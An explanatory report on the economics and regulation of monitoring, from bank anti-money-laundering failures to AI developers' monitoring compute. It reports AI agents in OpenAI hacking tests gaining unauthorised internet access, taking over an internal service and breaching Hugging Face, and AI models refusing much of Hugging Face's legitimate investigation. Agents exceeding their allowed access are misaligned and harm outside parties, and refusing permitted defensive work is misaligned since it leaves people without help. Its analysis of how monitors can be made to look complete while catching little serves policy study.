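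### Who pays for bank fraud

Until the 1990s, American and British banks handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals in opposite ways. If an American customer denied making a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible because the bank held the records. In 1992 hundreds of customers sued British banks and building societies over disputed withdrawals.

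*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) reports that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands grew careless under these rules and eventually suffered epidemics of cash-machine fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. *Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Schneier, 2005) attributes the problem to poor regulation in Britain and the Netherlands, which let banks pass the cost of fraud to their customers. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) concludes more generally that systems often fail because the organisations defending them don't bear the full cost of failure.

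A comparison of a few countries can't rule out other explanations, such as differences in the machines or the criminals. It also complicates the simple model in which firms spend more when they bear more of the loss. American banks bore more of the loss and spent less, apparently because they chose measures that worked. An AI deployer that became liable for harm might also choose more effective measures, such as improving its monitor's instructions or adding a probe, and its monitoring overhead could fall.

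Britain has since made banks bear much more of another kind of loss. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account, perhaps by posing as the police or a builder. Since October 7, 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most individual victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank makes the refund and recovers half of it from the firm that received the money. Sharing the refund matters for monitoring because the receiving firm runs the criminal's account and can often see unusual activity in it, but previously bore little of the loss.

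The rule clearly changed who pays. In its first three months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, firms returned 86% of victims' eligible losses. Its effect on the amount of fraud is much less clear. UK Finance counted about 20% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but the rule was in force for less than three months of that year, and losses fell by only 2%, to £451 million. In the first half of 2025, cases were 8% lower than a year earlier, but losses were 12% higher. Banks knew the rule was coming and may have improved their checks early, so comparing fraud before and after October 2024 could miss some of the rule's effect. Banks may also have become better at stopping small scams while criminals moved to larger ones.

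### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, is the best-documented case of a budget limiting how much was monitored. US law requires banks to watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the government. A bank that doesn't may keep profitable customers, while the harm falls mostly on the victims of the crimes that produced the money.

In October 2024 the bank and its US parent company pleaded guilty to breaking these rules. The Justice Department's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD accepted as true, covers January 2014 to October 2023. During that time senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which required each department to keep its budget level from year to year. TD spent less on its US money-laundering controls in the 2021 fiscal year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. The two executives responsible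 for the controls praised themselves in their annual self-assessments for staying within the flat budget.

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank's automated monitoring did not check 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which was 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value. The system did not cover domestic electronic transfers between banks, transfers between TD accounts, or most cheques. Employees proposed covering some of these in 2012, 2019 and 2020, without success.

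These percentages overstate the risk somewhat, because many of the skipped transactions were low-risk and a bank can have good reasons to monitor some payments less closely. But TD began to restrict what it monitored in 2008 and never systematically reviewed its choices after that. The flat budget made this older gap in monitoring harder to close. In August 2019, managers planning the next year's spending listed several monitoring projects as opportunities to reduce expenses. They postponed one partly because new detection rules would require new data and a lot of work, and the bank never finished it.

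The budget also affected the monitoring TD did carry out. Every alert took staff time to review, so managers had reason to prefer fewer alerts. Between 2014 and late 2022, the bank added no new detection rules and removed at least nine. For transactions involving high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that would reduce false alarms or have no effect. From 2018 to 2022, the bank tested the threshold of just one of its roughly 40 rules, so it had little idea what the others were missing.

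The bank monitored Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, with rules that would almost never flag anyone. TD began offering Zelle in 2017 and added Zelle payments to two existing rules in 2020. Those rules flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days. TD still told a regulator in 2021 that it was monitoring Zelle. An AI deployer could similarly report 100% coverage with a monitor whose threshold no realistic session would reach.

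FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces these rules, found in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) that TD knowingly spent about a tenth as much as its peers on money-laundering controls, though the bank did not admit to this finding. As early as 2016, the head of the bank's investigations unit reported a shortage of more than a dozen staff but recommended waiting before hiring. Alerts kept piling up. Once regulators were investigating, TD nearly doubled its staff for this work in the six months to May 2024, which suggests that it could have hired sooner.

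Three money-laundering networks moved about $671 million through TD accounts. The leader of one had tried numerous banks and moved most of the money through TD because its policies were by far the most permissive. The base rate of harm at a firm therefore depends partly on its own monitoring. An AI deployer that spends less on monitoring than its competitors may attract more than its share of malicious users, and its past records would then understate the harm it should expect.

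TD Bank's criminal penalty was $1.89 billion, a $1.43 billion fine plus $452 million in forfeited money, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Civil penalties brought the total to $3.1 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). That is about 16 months of profit at the bank's 2023 rate. TD also had to accept an independent monitor for three years. Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reports that the assets of TD's US banks were also capped at $434 billion.

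The $3.1 billion penalty comes to $310 million a year over ten years. Unless the flat budget saved more than that, TD would have done better to pay for proper monitoring. But its executives couldn't have known the size of the penalty in advance. In 2013 regulators had fined the bank only $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million of suspicious activity on time. The law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for every day that a bank lacks a working programme, but the Justice Department had never sought that maximum before the TD case, according to *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea* (2024). If executives in 2014 had expected a 10% chance of a $3.1 billion penalty over the next ten years, the expected cost would have been $31 million a year. A bank that cared only about money would then have skipped any monitoring that cost more than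 that.

Monitoring can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the budget. In November 2024, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Metro Bank £16.7 million for failing to monitor more than 60 million transactions, worth over £51 billion, between 2016 and 2020. The bank had bought an automated system, but an error in the data feed kept it from receiving transactions made on the day a customer opened an account, or any later ones until the bank updated the account record. Junior staff raised concerns in 2017 and 2018, but the bank didn't begin to fix the problem until 2019. A cheap daily count of transactions entering and leaving the data feed would probably have revealed the error within days.

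### Monitoring before the Hugging Face breach

Before August 2026, OpenAI did not monitor some of its models' workloads, including the hacking tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident estimates that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the monitoring at the time inadequate and notes that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later.

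TD was saving money, but OpenAI has given a different reason. In August, it said it had concentrated on what it saw as the riskiest work, namely internal use of its most capable models and its main reinforcement learning runs. The technical report describes the earlier focus more narrowly, as internal coding and not research. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards on purpose so that the tests would measure the models' full hacking ability. Neither account gives the cost of monitoring as a cause.

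People also missed chances to stop the agents, as the technical report's timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent use an improvised message board and notices unauthorised internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network, and on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test |
| July 5 | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service and shut it down |
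| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the breach and tells Hugging Face |

On June 27 a monitor flagged the scanning, but the response failed because staff linked it to a hacking test, where some hacking is normal, and let it continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board or why it mattered. More monitoring compute would have helped with that decision only if it had also produced a clearer explanation of what the agents were doing. Likewise, an alert a day before the breach would have prevented it only if staff had acted. This is presumably why OpenAI has since set its 30-minute deadline for clearing an alarm or pausing the work.

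Still, going without the monitoring looks like a poor financial choice in hindsight. The compute for OpenAI's investigation was worth roughly $7 million by the estimate in the section on human review, which at a 20% overhead would have paid for monitoring $35 million of inference. Nobody knew in advance that a breach would happen, but if OpenAI had thought there was a 10% chance of one, and that monitoring would certainly prevent it, the expected saving on the investigation alone would have justified monitoring $3.5 million of inference. Counting the damage to Hugging Face, where agents ran code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories, would have justified more, but Hugging Face bore that part of the loss.

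### Margins, rivals and scarce chips

Monitoring on the scale that OpenAI now describes could become a large expense for the whole industry. Analysts at the bank Barclays expect monitoring to add about $44 billion to AI developers' computing costs in 2027 and $76 billion in 2028, or about 18% in each year. Zhao (赵) reports their estimate in *“AI安全”的市场意义* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site about the market significance of AI safety. The table reconstructs the 2027 figure.

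| Use of compute | Cost before monitoring | Added by monitoring at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text) | $28 billion | $0 |
| Later training, mainly reinforcement learning | $104 billion | $21 billion |
| Inference | $114 billion | $23 billion |
| Total | $246 billion | $44 billion |

The analysts assume nearly every model in use in 2027 will be more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, developers will monitor all inference and later training for such models, and the overhead will be 20% for both. Each assumption probably raises the total. OpenAI's August policy required monitoring all inference that uses tools only for Astra, a stronger model than Sol. Its 20% figure was a percentage of inference alone, but reinforcement learning also uses compute to update the model. For ordinary chats, Anthropic's cascade suggests an overhead closer to 1%. If developers monitored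 all inference at 1% and later training at 20%, the added cost in 2027 would be about $22 billion, half the Barclays figure.

The estimate has some support. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that the company later extended its monitoring to all customers' use of Astra with tools, which takes significant compute. If agents come to account for most inference and other developers do the same, the 20% assumption will look more reasonable.

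Barclays also expects profit margins on inference to fall from over 80% at some developers to about 65% in the long run, as safety costs build up. Monitoring alone can't account for most of that drop. At an 80% margin, a developer spends $20 on computing for every $100 of revenue. A 20% overhead for monitoring adds $4, which leaves a margin of 76%. To reach 65%, the developer's costs would have to rise by 75%, or its prices would have to fall.

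Even a small monitoring cost can matter to a company with little or no profit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* (2025) reports that OpenAI's margin after the cost of running models for paying users rose from 52% at the end of 2024 to 70% in October 2025. But Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI barely broke even during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model, after salaries, marketing and other operating costs but before research and development. At a 70% margin, running models costs $30 per $100 of revenue. Monitoring that added 1% to that cost would take 30 cents, while monitoring that added 20% would take $6 and push a company that was breaking even into a loss.

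A developer could pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI has said it won't, though a spokesperson made that promise in August about the cost of monitoring internal research, before the company announced its monitoring of customers' use of Astra. Absorbing the cost avoids driving customers to a cheaper rival, but it also means that every dollar cut from the monitoring budget becomes profit, which gives managers a steady reason to look for cuts. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) predicts that the overhead will reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build leading models.

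Competition makes this worse because customers can't easily tell good monitoring from bad. At the 70% margin, a developer that spent 20% extra on monitoring would have to charge about 6% more to earn the same profit. A customer comparing two equally good models would have no obvious reason to choose the more expensive one, and would need to know the monitoring's coverage and recall to judge what the extra money buys. Delay has the same problem, since users notice slow replies but almost never notice the attacks that a monitor prevented.

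Developers also compete on speed of research. According to Zhao's account of the Barclays note, Western developers that have fallen behind typically catch up with the leading model within 35 to 40 days. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning could therefore have used up more than a third of a leader's advantage. Monitoring causes less visible delays. If a training run would take 100 days and OpenAI's chips are already fully used, a 20% overhead could add up to 20 days. Anthropic said in the same month that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue without a pause, as The Next Web reports. It has also argued that a company that slows down alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious rivals carry on, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. That argument was about pauses, and it applies much less strongly to monitoring,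 which slows development far less than stopping does and can continue for years.

Chips used for monitoring aren't available for anything else. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) described compute in May 2026 as constrained, with demand at a record high. When chips are scarce, a monitoring team has to compete for them with researchers and paying customers. Its results are also the hardest to show, because successful monitoring means that incidents don't happen.

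EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, while research and development driven by AI used about 12%. Anthropic published the estimates on September 17 and suggested that tracking such shares could help outsiders gauge the pace of AI development.

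The 6% is a share of research compute, not a monitoring overhead, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 20%. It leaves out the compute that serves customers, and probably the classifiers that check their conversations. It may also include work that isn't monitoring, such as research on how to train safer models, but EconoTimes does not say which activities Anthropic counted. A company could spend 6% of its research compute on safety studies and monitor none of its traffic. The figure also covers only eight days, so a single large experiment could change it considerably. It would be more useful if Anthropic published it every quarter, defined what it includes, and reported monitoring separately.

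### When each company relies on another

Many deployers rent a model from a developer and assume that the developer is watching for misuse, which can be an expensive assumption. A deployer might stand to lose $1,000,000 a year without monitoring and believe that the developer already prevents 90% of that. It would then expect only $100,000 in preventable losses, and on the same curve its best budget would be zero. If the developer is watching for something else, such as requests for help with weapons, the deployer loses the full $1,000,000, when a $216,000 budget would have reduced that loss to $316,000.

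The two companies also have different information. The developer can read its model's activations and spot the same attack against many customers. The deployer knows that a particular agent should not open the payroll database, and it will often learn first that something has gone wrong. Each therefore has a reason to monitor even if the other does it well. A contract assigning each company specific threats to monitor would cost little compared with either monitoring system.

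The response to the Hugging Face breach showed another weakness of relying on someone else's controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safety guardrails made them refuse a large part of the work. It switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai and ran it on its own infrastructure, which also kept sensitive data about the attack in-house. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that the defenders faced guardrails that were missing from the test that produced the attack.

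### Reasons to spend enough, and ways to spend too much

Deployers do have their own reasons to prevent harm to others, including their reputation. After the breach, OpenAI paused training, expanded its monitoring and accepted delays to its research, citing the incident and Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike scandals. Barclays compares the position of AI companies to that of Facebook's parent company in 2018, when a privacy scandal led it to hire tens of thousands of people for safety and compliance, and its share price relative to expected earnings fell about 40% from its peak. The fall may reflect the scandal, the cost of the hiring or both.

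Concern for reputation gives deployers more reason to monitor when people can trace harm to its source. The Hugging Face breach left extensive records, and OpenAI disclosed its role. A person who loses savings to a phishing email will rarely know which model wrote it, so the model's deployer risks little damage to its reputation. Reputational damage also tends to come late, as it did with the breach, because the public learns about weak monitoring only after it fails.

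Contracts can solve part of this problem. A hospital that rents an AI agent can require monitoring, the right to audit that monitoring, and compensation if the agent leaks patient records. The compensation shifts the loss from the hospital to the deployer. But contracts protect only the people who sign them, and Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's tests.

Insurance can also cover outsiders' losses. Suppose a deployer insures the whole $4,000,000 expected loss from the start of this section, and the insurer sets the premium equal to the expected loss that remains after monitoring. Each dollar of harm the deployer prevents then takes a dollar off its premium, so it will choose the $532,000 budget. This works only if the insurer can judge the monitoring. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, an insured deployer saves nothing by preventing harm and has less reason to monitor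 than it would without insurance. Insurers also lack the long loss records for AI that they have for cars and houses, so they will struggle to set the right discount.

Strong incentives can also lead to too much monitoring, or the wrong kind. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem for banks in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2011). If the fine for failing to report a suspicious transaction is too high, banks report almost everything, and investigators can no longer pick out the reports that matter. TD's records show a milder version of this problem. In 2019, a consultant told the bank that its outdated rules produced so many alerts that staff had less time for high-risk customers. TD needed different alerts as well as more of them, so only adding reviewers would have wasted part of the money.

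False alarms also impose costs on people other than the deployer. Suppose a missed harm costs $100, and a wrong refusal costs the deployer $10 and the user $40. If the deployer counts both costs of a refusal, it should block when the probability of harm is above 33%. If it ignores the user's $40, it will block above 9.1%, and people with legitimate requests, such as Hugging Face's investigators, will bear most of the cost. Making deployers liable for every missed harm but not for wrong refusals would push them to block at even lower probabilities of harm.

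When a monitor wrongly flags a conversation and a reviewer opens it, the user also loses some privacy, while the deployer pays only for the reviewer's time. Some customers won't accept this loss of privacy, and their refusal can leave monitors with too little context to recognise serious abuse. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes Private Safety Processing, an attempt to ease this conflict that would give OpenAI's safety systems more context for spotting patterns of abuse among customers with the strictest privacy requirements.

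## What regulators require

A regulator that thinks firms monitor too little can cap the harm that gets past monitoring (an outcome rule), prescribe the steps firms must take (a process rule), or set the amount of money, staff or compute they must commit (a resource rule). Payment firms face all three kinds of rule. The AI rules adopted by December 2026 are nearly all process rules, and none sets a level of monitoring, a recall target or a share of compute.

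### Limits on fraud

Under the transaction risk analysis exemption, a bank or other payment provider can skip Europe's extra authentication step for smaller online payments if its fraud rate is low enough. Solidgate's *Transaction risk analysis exemption* lists the limits for cards.

| Provider's fraud rate | Largest payment it can exempt |
|---|---|
| 0.13% or less | €100 |
| 0.06% or less | €250 |
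| 0.01% or less | €500 |

*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the regulation, defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type over 90 days. The rate includes fraud even when the provider later recovers the money. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the rate covers both authenticated and exempted payments. The provider must also analyse each payment in real time and can exempt only those that show no warning signs, such as abnormal spending.

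The exemption makes the value of extra monitoring jump at each fraud-rate limit. Suppose a provider handles €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter and €800,000 of them are fraudulent, a rate of 0.08%. It can exempt payments up to €100. If it cut fraud to €600,000, it could exempt payments up to €250, which would spare a million customers the extra step. If 3% of them would have given up at that step, and each lost payment costs the provider €10, the wider exemption is worth €300,000 a quarter. The improvement would also prevent €200,000 of fraud, so the provider should be willing to spend up to €500,000 on it. Cutting fraud to €650,000 would be worth only €150,000, because the provider still couldn't exempt payments above €100. Once it reached 0.06%, it would have to cut fraud by another five-sixths to exempt larger payments.

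The provider could also reach 0.06% without stopping any fraud. Taking on €400 million of very safe payments would lower its rate to about 0.057%. The rate also depends on which payments and which kinds of fraud are counted. The European Banking Authority's *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption* includes a question about whether a provider may calculate its rate for a single brand or product, which could let it group its safest payments under one brand and claim the exemption there. Another question is about whether to count "friendly" fraud, where customers dispute purchases they really made. Auditors have to check the calculation, which makes it harder to manipulate but doesn't remove the incentive to try.

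These limits will stay in place for some time. Most of the EU's new Payment Services Regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, which means late 2028 at the earliest. The regulation keeps an exemption for low-risk payments, but the technical standards on exemptions could change the limits. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect those standards a year after the regulation enters into force. The member states approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on October 29 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), and a committee of the European Parliament followed on December 1. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) gives December 14 as the date of the final vote.

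Card networks also set limits. Each month, Visa (2025) adds up the fraud reports and disputes on a firm's remote payments and divides the total by the number of settled payments, so a payment that is both reported as fraud and disputed can count twice. The table shows the thresholds in effect since April 1, 2026 in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, along with the fees listed in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a guide from the payment firm Checkout.com.

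| Firm | Ratio | Fee per case |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to 0.7% | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8, for merchants at 0.5% or more |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% or more (previously 2.2%) | $8 |

The thresholds apply only to firms with at least 1,500 cases a month, and Visa waives the fees the first time it identifies a firm in any 12 months. A repeat offender with 100,000 sales and 1,500 cases would owe $12,000 in fees for the month, but nothing if it had prevented one of those cases. Most merchants are far below the limit, because only about 0.2% of remote US debit payments are fraudulent, so the programme gives them no direct reason to monitor more. Their acquirers have more reason to press them to do so, because the acquirers' own limits are lower.

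Merchants can also improve their ratio by refunding customers. Basis Theory's *Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program 2026 Updates* describes how, at least in the past, a merchant close to the limit could refund every customer who seemed likely to dispute a charge. Visa still excludes from the ratio disputes that merchants settle early through its own refund tool, though it counts any fraud reports on the same payments. The customer is no worse off, but the ratio becomes a weaker measure of how well the merchant screens its orders.

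Rules that limit outcomes, such as fraud rates, work for payments because cardholders report fraud, so a bank that stopped monitoring would see its measured fraud rate go up. An AI deployer learns about most harm from its own monitors, so if a regulator capped the share of harmful sessions, the deployer could comply most easily by monitoring less carefully.

### New York's rules for bank monitoring

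Part 504, a New York Department of Financial Services regulation, sets out how banks must monitor transactions for money laundering. It took effect on January 1, 2017. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance* (2016) notes that federal law had never specified such a programme in this much detail.

The text, which Justia reproduces, is mostly a list of steps. A bank must base its monitoring on an assessment of its own risks, identify every source of relevant data, and check that the data reach the monitoring system complete and accurate. It must test the system from end to end before and after installing it. It must also document its detection rules, thresholds and assumptions, keep checking that they are still relevant, and set out who investigates alerts and how they decide. A bank that followed these steps would probably have caught the broken data feed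 that hid 60 million of Metro Bank's transactions.

No requirement on the list sets how much suspicious activity the system must catch. A bank could document a threshold that almost no customer will cross, test that the software applies it correctly, and have most of the required paperwork. Banks must keep reviewing their thresholds, which makes such a choice harder to defend, but an examiner still has to notice the problem.

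Part 504 also requires each programme to have the funding "to design, implement and maintain" a system that complies with the regulation, along with qualified staff or consultants to run it and decide on alerts. The rule sets no amount, so the required budget is whatever it costs to carry out the other steps. It may be most useful inside the bank, where a compliance officer can tell the finance director that a budget cut would itself break the rules. A rule like this might have helped the staff who worked under TD Bank's flat budget, but Part 504 doesn't cover TD's main US bank because it has a national charter.

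An earlier draft would have barred banks from changing their monitoring just because they lacked the staff to review its alerts. The final version only requires them to document the areas that need material improvement and what they are doing about them. The change is a loss, because raising the alert threshold to fit the number of reviewers is one of the easiest ways to hide an inadequate budget.

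To make banks take these requirements seriously, the regulation requires the board or a senior officer to certify every year that the bank complies, as Clifford Chance's *The New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Regulation "Clarifying" Transaction Monitoring* (2016) explains. People who have to sign usually want evidence first, so banks spend more on testing and documentation. Much of that cost is the same whether a bank handles a million transactions or a billion, so process rules tend to burden small firms most.

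Under the agreed text of the EU's new payment rules (Council of the EU, 2026), the payer's provider must monitor each payment before carrying it out, and the recipient's provider must do so before releasing the money. A provider that fails to monitor a payment is liable for the payer's loss. If the payer's provider can't show that both providers monitored the payment, it must refund the full amount unless the payer acted fraudulently.

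This gives providers a strong incentive to check every payment, because a provider that skips one payment in a thousand bears the fraud losses on those it skips. The incentive doesn't extend to the quality of the checks, because a provider can prove that it ran a check without proving that the check was any good. The text lists factors that every system must consider, including the amount, known fraud scenarios and signs of malware, but a score that takes little compute could use all of them, satisfy the rule and still miss most fraud.

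### The EU's AI rules

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them at work. A company that serves its own chatbot is mainly a provider. The Act's monitoring duties for deployers cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in machinery. These duties do not apply to many chatbots and coding agents.

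The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions for use. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. The article leaves them free to organise their own resources for human oversight. A bank or other financial firm can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to it.

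Deployers follow the provider's instructions, so a provider can make its product cheaper to use by asking for less monitoring. A hiring tool whose manual requires a weekly check of 200 decisions will cost more to run than one that requires only a brief monthly look at a dashboard. The Act requires providers to supply proper instructions but doesn't specify how many checks those instructions must include.

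These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

Providers have a separate duty to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to report serious incidents. It is less clear whether this duty applies yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* says these obligations began on August 2, 2026 for providers of AI in many regulated products. The postponement covers only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the monitoring duty is in a later chapter.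 But the article that defines "high-risk" is in one of the postponed sections. A cautious provider would start collecting data now, although it is hard to see how a regulator could enforce the duty before the definition applies.

The Omnibus also created a rule that comes close to an outcome standard. Since December 2, 2026, providers may not sell AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists content filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently less likely. The standard therefore gets stricter as monitors improve, and a provider that freezes its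 monitoring budget could be breaking the law a year later. The regulation does not define "sufficiently", so providers won't know how large a reduction they need until regulators or courts decide some cases.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the most relevant text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one example of a suitable safeguard. It also requires companies to give the people responsible for managing severe risks staff, money, access to information, and computing power appropriate to those risks. The company's management must oversee these resources.

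This is the only AI rule discussed here that explicitly requires companies to allocate compute to managing risk. It gives a head of safety grounds to ask the board for chips, much as Part 504 gives a compliance officer grounds to ask for money. But the company makes the first judgement about how much compute is appropriate, and can use it for any safety work, including tests before release. A signatory could therefore give its testers thousands of chips and monitor very little of its traffic.

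### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

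A developer that promises in its framework to monitor every internal agent can be fined for failing to do so, while the risk is much lower for one that promises to monitor "where appropriate". Developers therefore have an incentive to make vague promises, although outsiders can read the frameworks and criticise the weak ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas a company that spends $100 million a year on internal inference would save $20 million a year by dropping a monitoring system with a 20% overhead. The penalty is therefore a deterrent mainly because of the bad publicity it would bring.

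New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that issued Part 504. The office could draw on the department's decade of experience with rules on data feeds, thresholds and annual certificates. Most of those rules would suit AI monitoring well.

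Reporting deadlines that start at discovery have the same weakness as a cap on harmful sessions. A developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. OpenAI took about a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face breach, and that week would not have counted toward such a deadline. A law could reduce this problem by also requiring developers to have monitoring that can detect incidents.

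The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could set the first common level of monitoring for AI developers or, like the other rules, leave the level to each company.

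### Proposals for stricter rules

In August 2026, OpenAI called for changes to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The proposal targets the gap in monitoring that preceded the Hugging Face breach. It would also make competitors pay for monitoring that OpenAI had already decided to do, which gives OpenAI a commercial advantage but also removes a reason for every developer to underspend. OpenAI's published summary gives no minimum recall or coverage, and without these a developer could comply with a very weak monitor.

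Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further on enforcement but covers monitoring in less detail. It argues that transparency is no longer enough and calls for independent evaluators, government power to block dangerous models, and fines tied to worldwide revenue. A large developer can't treat fines that grow with its revenue as a minor business expense. Evaluators could also examine a developer's monitors, although the published summary does not mention this.

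*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for measuring monitoring compute. The proposal's main aim is to let outsiders verify that a company has moved compute away from making its models more capable. Each company would log everything its chips do, in chip-hours, and publish a breakdown about every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. The log would list monitoring as a separate type of work, and each monitoring entry would identify the work being monitored.

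Their illustrative company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse. Another 7% is idle. The remaining 21% serves customers, including 2% whose data go back into training. If the safeguards check only customers' traffic, monitoring uses 4% of all compute but adds about 19% (4 ÷ 21) to the inference it covers. If the company doubled its total compute by buying research chips, the 4% would fall to 2% with no change in monitoring.

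The breakdown also leaves it unclear where a company should put a system like OpenAI's, which watches the company's own agents, because it defines safeguard classifiers as monitors for misuse. The underlying log would be more informative, because an auditor could use it to find which training runs, tests and customer sessions no monitor had examined. The auditor could then calculate coverage for each kind of work, which no developer now has to publish.

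Dean and Larsen expect companies to look for loopholes. A company might describe research on more capable models as safety work, or move work to chips that the log doesn't cover. They think their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, the error could exceed the 4% for safeguards. They suggest adding the disclosures to companies' SB 53 frameworks at first, and later to financial reports, where false statements carry more serious legal consequences. They expect executives to check the numbers more carefully if they could be held responsible for them, as with Part 504's certificates.

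### Should there be a minimum share of compute?

Once companies publish these figures, a regulator could require them to spend a minimum share of their inference compute on monitoring, for example 5%. This would be a true resource rule. An auditor can count chip-hours far more easily than missed attacks, and the rule would not depend on anyone's estimate of how likely a disaster is. It would also protect the monitoring team's chips when researchers and customers want them. Careful companies would not be at a competitive disadvantage, because their rivals would have to pay for monitoring too.

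A minimum-compute rule would penalize efficient monitors. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, with an overhead of about 24%, would pass easily. The cascade that replaced them uses around 1% and would fail, even though it performed at least as well. Anthropic would have to quintuple its monitoring compute to comply, but the extra compute would not have to catch anything. The company could make its monitors write long explanations before each verdict, which did little for detection in Pramod and colleagues' tests, or switch off the cache when monitors reread long records. A company already at the minimum could not reduce its monitoring compute even if its researchers found a way to do the same monitoring with half as much.

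A single percentage would also suit some work much better than other work. An overhead of 5% might be generous for a chatbot that answers questions about train times and far too little for agents that can change a company's servers. The percentage would also go out of date quickly. If a given quality of monitoring became 13 times cheaper in a year while spending on inference stayed the same, a check that used 5% of that spending would use 0.4%. The rule also ignores human reviewers, so a deployer could meet it by replacing good investigators with mediocre software. Companies that now spend more than the minimum, such as OpenAI with its 20%, might treat it as permission to cut back.

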